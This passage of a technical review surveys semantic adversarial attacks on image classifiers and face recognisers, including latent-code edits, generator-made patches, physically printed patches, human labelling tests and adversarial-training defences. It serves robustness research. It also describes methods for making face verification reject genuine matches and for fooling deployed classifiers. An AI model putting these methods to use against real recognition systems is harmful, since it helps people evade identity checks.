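The second method produced better-looking images and more successful attacks. Qiu and colleagues used 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, and their images fooled a commercial face-verification service 67.7% of the time, even though they prepared the images without querying it. But the extra freedom makes the findings harder to describe. "Blonde hair" refers to the two ends of the blend, while the attack can apply the edit strongly in one place and weakly in another, using whatever arrangement misleads the network. If **β** succeeds where α fails, the arrangement matters, and "this network is confused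 by blonde hair" is too simple a description.

The same approach works on text. *CAT-Gen* (2020) attacks sentiment classifiers, which label passages as favourable or unfavourable. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), it generates new sentences by changing controllable attributes other than sentiment. A product review could be changed to describe a different kind of product while expressing the same opinion. If the classifier's label changed too, it would be treating some kinds of product as evidence of an unfavourable review.

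### Codes that people name afterwards

A list of attributes requires someone to label thousands of photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, avoided this by learning a disentangled code and naming the numbers in it afterwards. They trained one network to compress a handwritten digit into 20 numbers and another to redraw the digit from them. Training pushed the numbers to be statistically independent. It also penalised the code if a separate classifier could predict the digit from it, so that the numbers would represent handwriting style.

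People then looked at how each number changed the digit. Wang and colleagues selected eleven of the 20 that controlled meaningful features, including line thickness, rotation and the bend in a horizontal stroke. The attack adds an amount Δ*z* to one of these numbers and redraws the digit, sampling amounts at random from a gradually widening range. It uses only the classifier's predictions. Bending the horizontal stroke of a 7 was enough to change the prediction of LeNet, a small network with 99.1% accuracy on ordinary digits.

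They also tested whether a change found on one digit worked on others of the same class. More than 70% of such changes fooled LeNet on 20% of the new images. A finding like "a bent top stroke makes this network misread a 7" would hold for about one in five 7s, a real but limited weakness. Wang and colleagues used automatic similarity scores to check that an edit had not changed the image too much, but these scores cannot establish the true label.

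The method worked less well on faces than on digits. The code for a face consisted of 256 grids of 64 by 64 numbers, or 1,048,576 in all, although the photograph contained only 12,288. Wang and colleagues treated each grid as a single factor by adding the same amount to all of its entries, and they chose four that controlled lighting, smiling, beard and age. On a similarity score that gives identical images 100, attacked digits averaged about 82 and attacked faces about 31. Evidently, a change meant to affect one property of a face also affected much else.

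### Instructions in words

Image generators that follow written instructions seem to offer names for free. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a text and no source photograph. Their attack looks for an image that fits the text but that the victim classifier labels as something else:

find *x* in *S*(Text) such that *M*(*x*) is in *A*_Text.

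*S*(Text) is the set of images that match the instruction, *M* is the classifier, and *A*_Text is the set of answers that would be wrong for that instruction.

The generator is a diffusion model. An attacker could trace the gradient back through all of its noise-removal steps, but Hu and colleagues point out that the result may then fool the generator instead of the classifier, producing a picture that no longer matches the text. An attacker could also attack the half-finished picture at each step, but a change that helps early on may be useless by the end. Their method roughly forecasts the finished picture at each step, in one to four large jumps, and finds a change to the current picture that would make the classifier wrong about the forecast. It then makes that change and takes the next ordinary step. The method also runs a second copy of the process without the attack and keeps the two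 within a set distance of each other.

Hu and colleagues report that their images fool unfamiliar classifiers more often than those of earlier methods. They also produced the first three-dimensional adversarial objects made from text alone. But engineers need a description of what misled the classifier, and the text in this method describes only what the picture shows. If the prompt is "a school bus" and the classifier labels the image "tractor", the cause could be the angle, the paint, the background or something too subtle to see. Comparing the attacked picture with its unattacked copy would narrow this down, but a person would still have to describe the difference.

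Vague instructions also make it harder to define an error. If the text specifies only a dog and the classifier predicts a particular breed, the prediction may be correct. Hu and colleagues use the hierarchy of class labels to settle such cases.

### Easier names or more discoveries

The table compares the image methods by when the change gets its name and what kind of weakness the search would miss.

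| Method | What the search controls | When people name the change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Two colour shifts | Before the search | Anything about shape or pose |
| Alcorn and colleagues | Six numbers for pose | Before the search | Texture and background |
| Joshi and colleagues | Strengths of listed attributes | Before the search | Anything off the list, such as a face mask |
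| Qiu and colleagues | Where and how strongly to apply a listed attribute | Before, but only in part | Anything off the list |
| Wang and colleagues | One number or grid in a learned code | After training the generator | Properties that the code does not separate |
| Hu and colleagues | The whole picture, within an instruction | After the attack | Pictures that do not fit the instruction |

A fixed list is the better choice for auditing a known concern, such as whether a face recogniser copes with eyeglasses. The result is easy to state, and failing to find an error is also informative because the search covered a small, well-defined set of changes. A list is a poor way to find weaknesses like the coloured circles that made a network label bees as flies, since nobody would have thought to include them. Li and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers, which varies two numbers with no meaning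 assigned in advance, can find more unexpected weaknesses than a list, and the patches that Casper and colleagues made with a large generator can reveal still more. With both methods, people have to look at the results and name what they see.

### Why searching a code favours visible changes

Even when nobody has named the permitted changes, searching a generator's latent code should give a more readable result than pixel noise. The search is limited to images the generator can produce, which excludes most kinds of noise.

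Suppose a generator turns a code *z* into an image. Its Jacobian, *J*, is a table of slopes that gives the rate at which each pixel changes as each number in the code changes. Write *g* for the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is *J*ᵀ*g*. A small step of size η in that direction changes the code by η*J*ᵀ*g*, and therefore changes the image by approximately

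η *J* *J*ᵀ *g*.

A pixel-level attack that followed its gradient directly would change the image by η*g*.

Suppose a generator has one code number, which brightens both pixels of a two-pixel image equally. Then *J* is the column (1, 1). If *g* = (0.9, −0.7), the classifier's loss rises most when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. The code's gradient is *J*ᵀ*g* = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the resulting change to the image is (0.2, 0.2), leaving out η. The gradient *g* is the sum of an even brightening, (0.1, 0.1), and a contrast between the pixels, (0.8, −0.8). The contrast makes up most of *g*, but it adds nothing to the code's gradient because the generator cannot produce it.

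The search through the code then has to move the image about eight times as far as the pixel-level attack to raise the loss by the same amount, which makes the change easier to see. Per unit of distance, the pixel-level attack raises the loss by √(0.9² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.14, while the even brightening raises it by only 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14.

The factor *J* *J*ᵀ also amplifies the directions in which the generator changes the image most. Suppose a unit change in one code number moves the image by 10 units, and a unit change in another moves it by 0.1 units in a perpendicular direction. *J* *J*ᵀ multiplies the gradient along the first direction by 100 and along the second by 0.01. In a face generator, the strong directions tend to be broad changes such as pose or lighting, so the attack mostly changes those.

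This argument covers small steps and depends entirely on the generator. If the generator can draw fine detail, its pictures can contain noise. In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) trained a generator to return almost the same picture but change the label the classifier gives it, and report a success rate of 85.74% for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence because the classifier was training alongside the generator and learning to give the generated pictures the target label. Work on face recognition from 2026 more fairly compares a generator that suppresses noise with one that doesn't.

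### Face recognition in 2026

A face recogniser turns each photograph into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. Shapira and colleagues designed an attack called BoundStyle to make it reject a genuine match. They first find a latent code *l* from which StyleGAN3, a face generator, redraws the person's photograph almost exactly. The attack then looks for a change δ to the code that minimises

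sim( *F*(*C*(*G*(*l* + δ))), *F*(*C*(*x*ₑ)) ).

*G* is the generator, *C* crops and aligns the face, *F* is the recogniser, *x*ₑ is the stored photograph of the same person, and "sim" measures how similar the two lists are. BoundStyle follows the gradient for 30 steps. If δ grows longer than a limit β, BoundStyle shrinks it back to β, as PGD does with pixel changes.

DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that also searches a generator's latents, turned out to add hidden pixel noise, so Shapira and colleagues separated each attack's pixel changes into coarse and fine patterns. On their scale, where a larger radius means finer detail, more than 90% of BoundStyle's change lay within a radius of about 15, compared with about 30 for DiffPrivate. Filters that remove fine detail restored at most 6 percentage points of accuracy against BoundStyle. Attacks that search latents can therefore differ in how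 much they depend on noise, and the visible edit is a much better guide to the classifier's error with BoundStyle than with DiffPrivate.

The researchers collected the changes BoundStyle made to the code when attacking a ResNet recogniser and calculated the five main directions in which they varied. They looked at the faces that moved furthest along each direction. The first direction made people look older, with thinner hair and more beard. The second changed the lighting and the shape of the nose, the third made faces younger and smoother, the fourth turned the head, and the fifth altered the width of the face. Most of these changes have simple names, although nobody had listed them beforehand.

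The researchers named each direction from their own interpretation of a few faces, and the second direction mixes two properties. A larger difficulty concerns the true label. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge whether pairs of photographs from two collections of faces, LFW and VGG-Face, showed the same person. The table compares their accuracy on genuine matches with the average accuracy of seven recognisers on the same two collections.

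| Limit β | People | Recognisers, LFW | Recognisers, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |

At every limit, the recognisers did better than the people. With β = 3, people thought the edited photograph showed someone else two-thirds of the time, so it is doubtful that a recogniser makes a mistake when it agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test, but they also used it to calculate the five directions. Ageing and head pose may be real weaknesses of the recogniser, or they may partly be ways of turning one face into another. Repeating the analysis at β = 1 would help distinguish these possibilities.

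The defence, StyleAT, fine-tunes a recogniser on attacked faces. Each round includes ordinary photographs, faces edited by a quick three-step version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with pixel noise added by PGD. The recogniser learns to keep each attacked face closer to another photograph of the same person than to the most similar stranger. Nobody has to name the weakness, because the training uses the attacked images directly.

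On LFW, StyleAT raised the accuracy of the ResNet recogniser from 70.8% to 84.3% at β = 2 and from 39.5% to 50.7% at β = 3, without lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also raised accuracy against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training, from 33.8% to 47.2% at the strongest setting. The gains on VGG-Face were much smaller. At β = 3, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.3%, a difference of about one pair out of 156.

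In these tests, the attacker knew the defended model. StyleAT did far better when the attacker had prepared the images on the undefended version. Against the strongest DiffPrivate attack on LFW, it raised the accuracy of a second recogniser, RepVGG, from 38.0% to 88.9%, compared with 69.9% for the best simple filter. Protection against one kind of visible change evidently does not always carry over to another, since a defence trained on patches covering part of the face, without whole-face edits, lowered ResNet's accuracy against BoundStyle at β = 3 from 39.5% to 35.4%.

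### Attacking an attribute without showing it

Another drawback of generators is that editing a sensitive attribute can change other features too. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, used the face generator StyleGAN2 to make faces look more feminine, but the edits also exaggerated their smiles and added heavy make-up. Making faces look more masculine added wrinkles. If a smile classifier changes its prediction on such pictures, the changed smile may be the reason, so the test can't show whether gender affects the classifier.

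Shukla's alternative keeps the picture looking the same. It uses a second classifier that predicts gender and shares all of the smile classifier's layers except the last. PGD, or a one-step version of it, adds faint pixel noise that makes the gender classifier wrong. If the smile classifier's answer changes too, Shukla takes this as a sign that the smile classifier depends on gender. The attack targets a named attribute, but the name comes from the second classifier's label, and a person looking at the picture would see no change in gender.

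Training on these images improved the smile classifier, a ResNet-18, from 84.29% to 91.91% accuracy. One measure of unfairness, which adds up the differences between men and women in how often the classifier makes each kind of error, fell from 0.088 to 0.050. The results for other attributes were mixed. A classifier of big noses became slightly more accurate, but its unfairness rose from 0.332 to 0.354.

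Better training results do not show that the noise affected only gender. The two classifiers share almost all of their layers, so noise aimed at gender could disturb the smile score through interference between unrelated features. A useful control would aim noise of the same strength at an unrelated attribute, such as whether the person is wearing a hat. If the smile classifier's output changed just as often, the original result would not be evidence that the classifier relies on gender.

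## Changing one latent code until the label flips

Shukla's attack leaves no visible trace of the attribute it targets, but in the digit attack by Li and colleagues, a person can follow the edit from the original 0 or 1 to the version that MobileNet-V2 gets wrong. Li and colleagues present this as an explanation of the network's weakness. That explanation holds only if the edited digit is still the same digit, and they report no test in which people labelled the edited images.

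They also attacked a MobileNet-V2 trained to classify surface defects in hot-rolled steel strip. The dataset contains 1,800 images covering six kinds of defect, and the network labelled 98.96% of unaltered images correctly.

### Splitting the code into three parts

A digit's code consists of noise numbers *z*₁, label numbers *z*₂ that specify the digit, and two free numbers *z*₃ that have no meaning assigned in advance. For steel, the three parts contain 100, 6 and 2 numbers. Li and colleagues used only two free numbers because more would have made the original image harder to redraw accurately.

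Besides the generator *G* and a discriminator, the system has two networks that read codes from an existing image. The encoder *E* estimates the noise numbers, and a network called *Q* estimates the label and the free numbers. From an image *x*, the system draws two pictures:

*x*_R = *G*( *E*(*x*), *Q*₂(*x*), *Q*₃(*x*) ) and *x*_V = *G*( *E*(*x*), *z*₂, *z*₃ ).

The first is a reconstruction, which redraws the original from its own code. The second is a variant, which keeps the noise numbers but uses a label and free numbers supplied from outside.

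### Two training stages

In the first stage, the generator learns to reconstruct the originals and to make variants that the discriminator classifies as real. The free numbers for each variant are random, and *Q* has to recover them from the finished picture. This is only possible if the numbers visibly affect the picture, so training pushes the generator to give them a visible effect, though nobody specifies which one. The idea comes from InfoGAN, an earlier generator that also learned its categories without labels. Li and colleagues instead tied the label numbers to the dataset's labels, so that the code for "3" produces a 3.

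The second stage adds the victim classifier. Let *p* be MobileNet-V2's confidence, on a variant, in the class that *Q* read from the reconstruction. Apart from a constant weight, the new loss term simplifies to

−log(1 − *p*).

This term is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.99 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the generator until random settings of the free numbers tend to produce pictures that MobileNet-V2 gets wrong. Li and colleagues say they used only the victim's predictions, not its gradients. However, their training rule follows the gradient of this term, and computing that gradient would normally require working back through the victim.

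Another term penalises variants that look unlike the original, as measured by SSIM, a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. For digits, the attack term has a weight of 0.75 and the similarity term a weight of 1. For steel, the weights are 2.5 and 0.01, so the similarity term has very little influence.

### Searching outward in steps of 0.01

To attack a particular digit, Li and colleagues read its noise and free numbers, set the label numbers to the known class and start from the reconstruction. They search a growing rectangle around the two free numbers. If these start at 0.20 and −0.10, the first rectangle covers 0.19 to 0.21 for one and −0.11 to −0.09 for the other. After 50 steps, it covers −0.30 to 0.70 and −0.60 to 0.40. At each step, they generate images from points on the rectangle's four edges and submit them to MobileNet-V2. The search ends at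 the first misclassification, after 200 steps, or when the free numbers reach the end of their range.

Changing both free numbers widens the gap that makes MobileNet-V2 label the 0 a 7. For the 1, changing only one of them reshapes the lower left corner. As the edit continues, confidence in "1" falls from 100% to 53.70%, then the label switches to "5" with 58.62% confidence, which rises to 99.99%. ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-50 also changed their labels along this series, though after different amounts of editing. In the steel example, the edit visibly changes the depth of a defect called "patches".

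A series like this is more useful to an engineer than a single adversarial image, because it also shows how much change was needed to flip the label. An engineer who saw the two digits might suspect that MobileNet-V2 relies too heavily on the lower left of the stroke.

### Success, transfer and similarity

Li and colleagues evaluated the attack on five samples of 100 images from each dataset. The table compares it with the pixel-level attack PGD, set to change the images by the same average distance. The transfer rows give the percentage of images that fooled both MobileNet-V2 and the second network. A lower similarity loss means the attacked image looks more like the original.

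| | Digits, Li and colleagues | Digits, PGD | Steel, Li and colleagues | Steel, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled MobileNet-V2 | 88.61% | 100% | 85.98% | 100% |
| Also fooled ResNet-18 | 87.76% | 3.18% | 75.98% | 43.14% |
| Also fooled ResNeXt-50 | 86.92% | 4.66% | 71.07% | 53.92% |
| Similarity loss | 0.1181 | 0.2332 | 0.1200 | 0.2244 |

Most of the other pixel-level attacks also succeeded on all or nearly all images, but the latent edits transferred better between networks. They fooled MobileNet-V2 on 88.61% of digits and both MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-18 on 87.76%, so 99% of the digits that fooled the first network also fooled the second. Square, the pixel-level attack that most often fooled both networks, did so on 41.98% of digits.

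The similarity comparison is much less convincing. At the latent edits' average distance of 15.86, PGD changes a digit about sixteen times as much as DeepFool needed to. Li and colleagues had also trained their generator to do well on SSIM, the score used in this comparison. Even so, one variant of PGD matched their result on steel, at 0.1200, and came fairly close on digits, at 0.1496.

### Whether the edited digit is still the same digit

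Li and colleagues take the true label from the generator's label code. If the code is 0, they count the picture as a 0 and any other answer from the classifier as an error. During training, *Q* checks that the intended label can be recovered from each variant. But *Q* is a neural network trained alongside the generator, so it can recover the intended label from pictures that a person would label differently. Training *Q* on real digits with correct labels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

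The edits are large enough to turn one digit into another. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 15.86 is equivalent to switching about 250 of the 4,096 pixels between black and white, or 6% of the image. Some of that distance comes from imperfect reconstruction. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the true label with as few pixels as possible. They succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of about 26 of 784 pixels, or 3%. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. Size alone doesn't show that an edit changed the digit, since thickening every stroke of a 0 changes many pixels but leaves it a 0.

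A similarity score such as SSIM also cannot establish whether the edited image still belongs to its original class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could always label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

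Li and colleagues treat the high transfer as a strength of the attack. The edits are indeed unlikely to work through hidden noise tailored to MobileNet-V2, because such noise hardly transfers between these networks. But transfer would also be high if the edits had really turned the 0 into a 7. ResNet-18 labels 99.45% of ordinary digits correctly, so it would label nearly all such 7s as 7s, and Li and colleagues would count each one as a successful attack.

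The attack's success against defended networks is ambiguous for the same reason. If an edit turns a digit into a real 7, a network defended against small pixel changes should still label it a 7. The latent edits fooled a MobileNet-V2 adversarially trained on PGD images 87.34% of the time, but only 27.00% of the time with edits smaller than 15.86.

### What people saw in similar experiments

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to label digits from comparable attacks. One tool, Sinvad, adds a random amount to one number in a latent code. It edited images of the digit 5 until LeNet misclassified them. People accepted all the resulting images as handwritten digits but labeled only 58% of them as 5s. The label was preserved in 54% of images from a second tool, which changes a generator's internal activations, and in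 99% of images made with slight pixel changes.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a generator with a label code, as Li and colleagues did. With the larger of two step sizes, 96 of the generated images fooled the classifier. Human assessors agreed that 67 of these were digits and that 42 still showed the intended digit. Giving the generator a digit's label code evidently does not guarantee an image of that digit.

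Li and colleagues stop their search where the classifier's answer changes, and the latest results suggest that images from this point can look implausible to people. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, blended the codes of two digits until a small network changed its answer, and kept only images that passed a similarity check based partly on SSIM. Human reviewers accepted only 11 of 25 as plausible examples of their class. After the researchers moved each starting code 40% of the way towards the generator's average code, which makes the digits more typical, the reviewers accepted 20 of 25. These samples are small, but the change takes little computation, and Li and colleagues' search could use it too.

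People can also disagree about borderline digits. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 246 people labelled 19,943 digits generated to make a classifier uncertain or two classifiers disagree. The participants disagreed on more than half of the images.

The most favourable evidence that training a generator against its victim need not spoil the labels comes from *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019). The method resembles the second training stage, because it takes a trained digit generator with a label code and trains it further to fool a particular classifier. People saw the intended digit 80% of the time when the victim was a classifier with proven resistance to small pixel changes, and 90% of the time when it was an ordinary one. Without the extra training, the figure for the resistant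 classifier was 66%. Dunn and colleagues had to restrain the attack, however, because the images became noticeably unrealistic when it dominated training, and they warn that the correct label may then change.

Attacks seem much less likely to change the true class of a scene photograph than that of a digit, since a bedroom has many identifying features and a 1 differs from a 7 by a few strokes. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), the majority vote of three workers matched the intended label for 99.2% of 4,800 attacked images, most of them scenes.

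Of these experiments, the one by Dunn and colleagues is probably the closest match, since it combines a label code, training against the victim and an ordinary classifier. If 90% of Li and colleagues' successful edits kept their true label, the true success rate on digits would be about 80% instead of 88.61%. If only 44% did, the share calculated from Maryam and colleagues' figures (42 of 96), it would be about 39%. The attack probably finds some real errors, but determining whether the widened 0 is one of them requires asking people what digit they see.

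### A path shaped by the attack

If people still see a 0, the gap is a visible change that causes a real error, but it might not be a common variation in handwriting. The first training stage ties the free numbers to variation that looks realistic. The second stage alters the generator so that changing those numbers fools MobileNet-V2, and the gap may have appeared or grown during that stage. Running the same search with the first-stage generator would show how often the error occurs without the second stage.

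Names chosen after the search may also fit poorly. Changing the same two free numbers opens a gap in a 0 and reshapes the corner of a 1, so neither number has a fixed meaning like "slant" or "line width". Each may also change several properties at once, so the gap may be only the change the researchers noticed. The few series they show don't establish that other 0s with a gap at the lower left would be labelled 7.

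### A labelling test

The test would begin with about 100 digits on which the attack succeeded, spread evenly over the ten classes. For each one, the researchers would prepare five versions:

- the original
- the reconstruction
- the image halfway along the path to the error
- the first image that MobileNet-V2 gets wrong
- a control, edited by the same pixel distance in a direction that leaves MobileNet-V2's answer correct

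The reconstruction would show whether redrawing alone had damaged the digit. The control would show whether people have trouble with any edit of that size, or mainly with those that change the network's label.

Each participant should see only one version of any digit, because someone who has just seen the original 0 will tend to see a 0 again. Tramèr and colleagues left half of the images unedited, which is a good check on whether participants are paying attention. All their labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unedited digits. The survey should ask "Which digit is this?" and offer the ten digits and "not a digit" as answers, like Riccio and Tonella's survey. It should not ask whether the image looks edited, which Fazlija and colleagues measured. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adds an "unsure" option and reports how often people choose it as a measure of ambiguity.

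Twenty people per image would be a reasonable number. Riccio and Tonella used two, as did Maryam and colleagues, and both studies left out images when the two people disagreed about whether the image was valid. That rule is poor for this purpose because it discards borderline digits, which are the ones in dispute. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement, which would be 14 people out of 20. If at least 14 chose the original digit, MobileNet-V2 made a real error. If at least 14 chose the same different digit, the true label changed, and the network was right if it gave that answer. Any other result would be ambiguous and should not count as a success.

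With 100 digits, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish Dunn and colleagues' 80% from Riccio and Tonella's 58%. The digit 1 needs a larger sample, because workers in Song and colleagues' experiments chose the intended class for only about half of the generated 1s.

MobileNet-V2's confidence cannot replace this test. Wei and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the uncertainty of a VGG network and that of their participants. The correlation rose to 0.74 after they trained the network on people's answers. The 53.70% confidence in "1" just before the switch is therefore weak evidence of whether a person would hesitate over the same image.

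The steel images would need trained inspectors, since most people could not tell the six defects apart. They are arguably the more urgent case, because the second stage put so little weight on keeping the edited images similar to the originals.

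## Searching an image generator for features that fool a classifier

An attack that adjusts only two numbers can reshape a digit, but it cannot add a new object to a photograph. Casper and colleagues searched a much larger space, the internal activations of BigGAN, which can generate images of all thousand ImageNet classes. Searching a space this large can find features that nobody thought to list, such as the coloured circles that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies.

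### How the search works

BigGAN generates an image through a series of blocks, each passing a feature map (a stack of grids of activations) to the next. The attack adds an array of numbers, δ, to the feature map that one block outputs. The later blocks turn the altered map into an image, so changing δ tends to change shapes and textures instead of isolated pixels. BigGAN's weights stay fixed, though Casper and colleagues got better results by also slightly changing its input code.

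In the most successful version, the picture is a square patch. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Generate the patch from the current δ.
2. Choose a source photograph, a transformation and a position at random, and paste the patch in.
3. Give the result to the classifier and calculate the loss.
4. Trace the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, and adjust δ to lower the loss.

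Written out, the search looks for the δ that minimises

the average over *x*, *t* and *l* of *L*( *C*(*A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*)), *y*_target ) + *L*_reg( *A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*) ).

*A* is the procedure that makes the attacked image from a source photograph *x*, a transformation *t* and a position *l*. *C* is the classifier under attack, and *L* is the negative log of its confidence in the target class. The second term, *L*_reg, describes how the patch should look.

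Averaging the loss over photographs makes the attack universal. Suppose one patch gives 90% confidence in the target class on one photograph and 0.1% on nine others. Its average loss is (0.1 + 9 × 6.9)/10 ≈ 6.2. A patch that gives only 30% confidence on all ten has an average loss of 1.2, so the search selects it instead. Averaging over transformations similarly favours patches that still work when transformed. For patches, the transformations are colour shifts, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, and most of them will disrupt a pattern that depends on exact pixel values.

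### What makes a disguise

The easiest way to make a classifier answer "pufferfish" may be to draw something like a pufferfish, which would tell engineers very little. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted patches that people could describe but that did not resemble the target class. They call these patches disguised, although the purpose is to show people which realistic features cause mistakes, not to deceive them. The full version of the second term is

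*L*_reg(*a*) = λ₁ TV(*a*) + λ₂ *L*_fake( *D*(*P*(*a*)) ) + λ₃ *H*( *C′*(*P*(*a*)) ) − λ₄ *L*( *C′*(*P*(*a*)), *y*_target ).

*P* extracts the patch from the attacked image *a* and enlarges it. The λs set the weight of each part. TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages fine noise. Every version of the attack includes TV, and the other three parts are there to disguise the patch.

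*D* is BigGAN's discriminator, and *L*_fake is large when the discriminator classifies the patch as generated, so this part favours patches that look real. *H* is the entropy of a helper classifier *C′*, which measures how evenly the helper spreads its confidence across classes. With a thousand classes, entropy is 6.9 when all are equally likely and 0 when the helper is certain of one. Lowering it makes the patch look like some definite class, but that class could be the target itself. The last part therefore has a minus sign, so that it rewards patches for which the helper has low confidence in the target class. The patch can resemble any other class.

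The helpers were adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which made the patches easier to interpret. This fits the earlier finding that such classifiers have gradients that are easier to interpret. With an ordinary helper, the search could probably satisfy the disguise terms with noise that a network classifies as a crane or a teapot but a person wouldn't recognize as either.

The disguise terms are not always necessary. Patches made without them for "barbershop" contained barber-pole stripes, which is a reasonable association. Those for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues consider a socially harmful bias. Patches made without disguise terms also led them to try a traffic light on a bee.

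### Four ways to insert the feature

| Variant | What the attack changes | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A generated square covering 1/16 of the image | Any photograph, any position |
| Region | A square column through the generator's feature map, limited to 1/8 | Generated images, one fixed position |
| Generalised patch | The most altered part of a region attack, cut out in any shape | Any photograph, any position |
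| Channel | A quarter of the grids in the feature map, over their full area | Generated images, usually of one class |

A region attack replaces all the activations at one place in the feature map, and the generator's later blocks blend the new feature into the surrounding picture. The result looks less pasted-on than a patch, but the attack only works on images whose activations the attacker can edit. To make a generalised patch, Casper and colleagues subtracted the original image from the attacked one, smoothed the differences and kept the 10% of pixels that had changed most. They could then paste this cut-out into ordinary photographs.

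Channel attacks are like changing only the red values in a photograph, except that a grid in BigGAN may control something more complicated than a colour. These attacks mostly altered texture, and they easily fooled the classifier on a single image. Casper and colleagues had difficulty making universal ones, so they settled for changes that worked across generated images of one source class. They show the best 5 of 16 attempts. Patch attacks are generally the best choice for debugging because they worked most reliably and an engineer can try them on real photographs.

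### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of the method matter, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack on ResNet-50. The first was the full method, and the next four each left out a different one of its parts: the generator, the realism term, the entropy term or the term that penalises resemblance to the target. The sixth kept the generator but dropped all three disguise terms. The seventh also dropped the generator, which made it the pixel-level patch that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017.

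For each version, they generated patches for randomly chosen target classes until they had 250 that the ResNet-50 did not assign to the target class when shown alone. For each patch, they then averaged the network's confidence in the target class over 100 photographs containing it. The pixel-level patches were the least effective of the seven versions and passed the disguise check at the third-lowest rate. Some of the other versions gave up some success for better disguise, and the weights λ control this tradeoff.

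As a baseline, Casper and colleagues tested whether the patches work better than showing the classifier a picture of the target. They shrank natural images of the target class and pasted them in as patches, which gave a mean confidence in the target class of 0.0024. Patches cropped from the centre of such images gave 0.0018. Guessing evenly among a thousand classes would give 0.001, so an ordinary small picture of the target has almost no effect. The optimised patches must therefore contain something more influential than an average picture of their target class. However, the comparison favours the optimised patches a little, because the researchers did not search through many natural images for the most effective one.

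The disguise check also depends on the victim's own label. As a rough substitute for human judgement, Casper and colleagues measured how confidently a separate network, Inception-v3, assigned each patch to its disguise class. The full method and the version without the realism term scored highest, so the discriminator seems to add little on this measure. However, another network's confidence is weak evidence that a person would recognise the object.

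### Printed patches

Casper and colleagues made another 100 disguised patches with the full method, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence in the target class, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The ResNet-50 had labelled all nine objects correctly when no patch was present. Across the 90 photographs, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

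That is far above the pasted-image baseline, so the patches do not rely on exact digital pixel values. The large standard deviation means that results varied greatly between photographs. The 90 results are not independent, because each patch was photographed nine times. The standard error of the mean would be 0.034 if they were independent, and about 0.10 if all nine photographs of a patch always gave the same result.

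The test covers a small part of what can happen to a printed patch. *AdvScene* (2026) lists changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting as well as printing, camera capture and sensor noise. It argues that training a patch over random transformations improves the patch but does not settle how to evaluate it, and proposes testing one fixed patch under controlled changes in the same reconstructed scene. For debugging, such a test would show whether a pattern causes the error from across a room or only close up.

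### Transfer from an ensemble

The patches so far were optimised using the internal settings of the ResNet-50 they attacked. For a black-box test, Casper and colleagues optimised patches and generalised patches against seven other networks at once: AlexNet, VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They then tested these patches on an ordinary ResNet-50.

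Many of the attacks failed, though a "sizable fraction" reached a mean confidence above 0.1. The paper shows the best 5 of 64 for each of the two variants. Two of the seven training networks had the same architecture as the victim, so the test is weaker evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar architecture than the number of networks suggests.

### How selection changes the figures

The ten printed patches were the best tenth of their batch, so their mean confidence of 0.312 is not an estimate for a typical patch. If the other 90 had no effect, the mean for all 100 would be 0.031. The true mean is probably between these two figures. Casper and colleagues chose the ten before photographing them, so the physical results did not influence the choice. They report that confidence fell by less than half from the digital test, so the digital mean for these ten was below about 0.62.

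The ten best patches also probably over-represent target classes that are easy to reach. The patches had random targets, and the researchers attribute much of the variation in success to this randomness. An engineer who studies only the best ten will learn little about the other classes.

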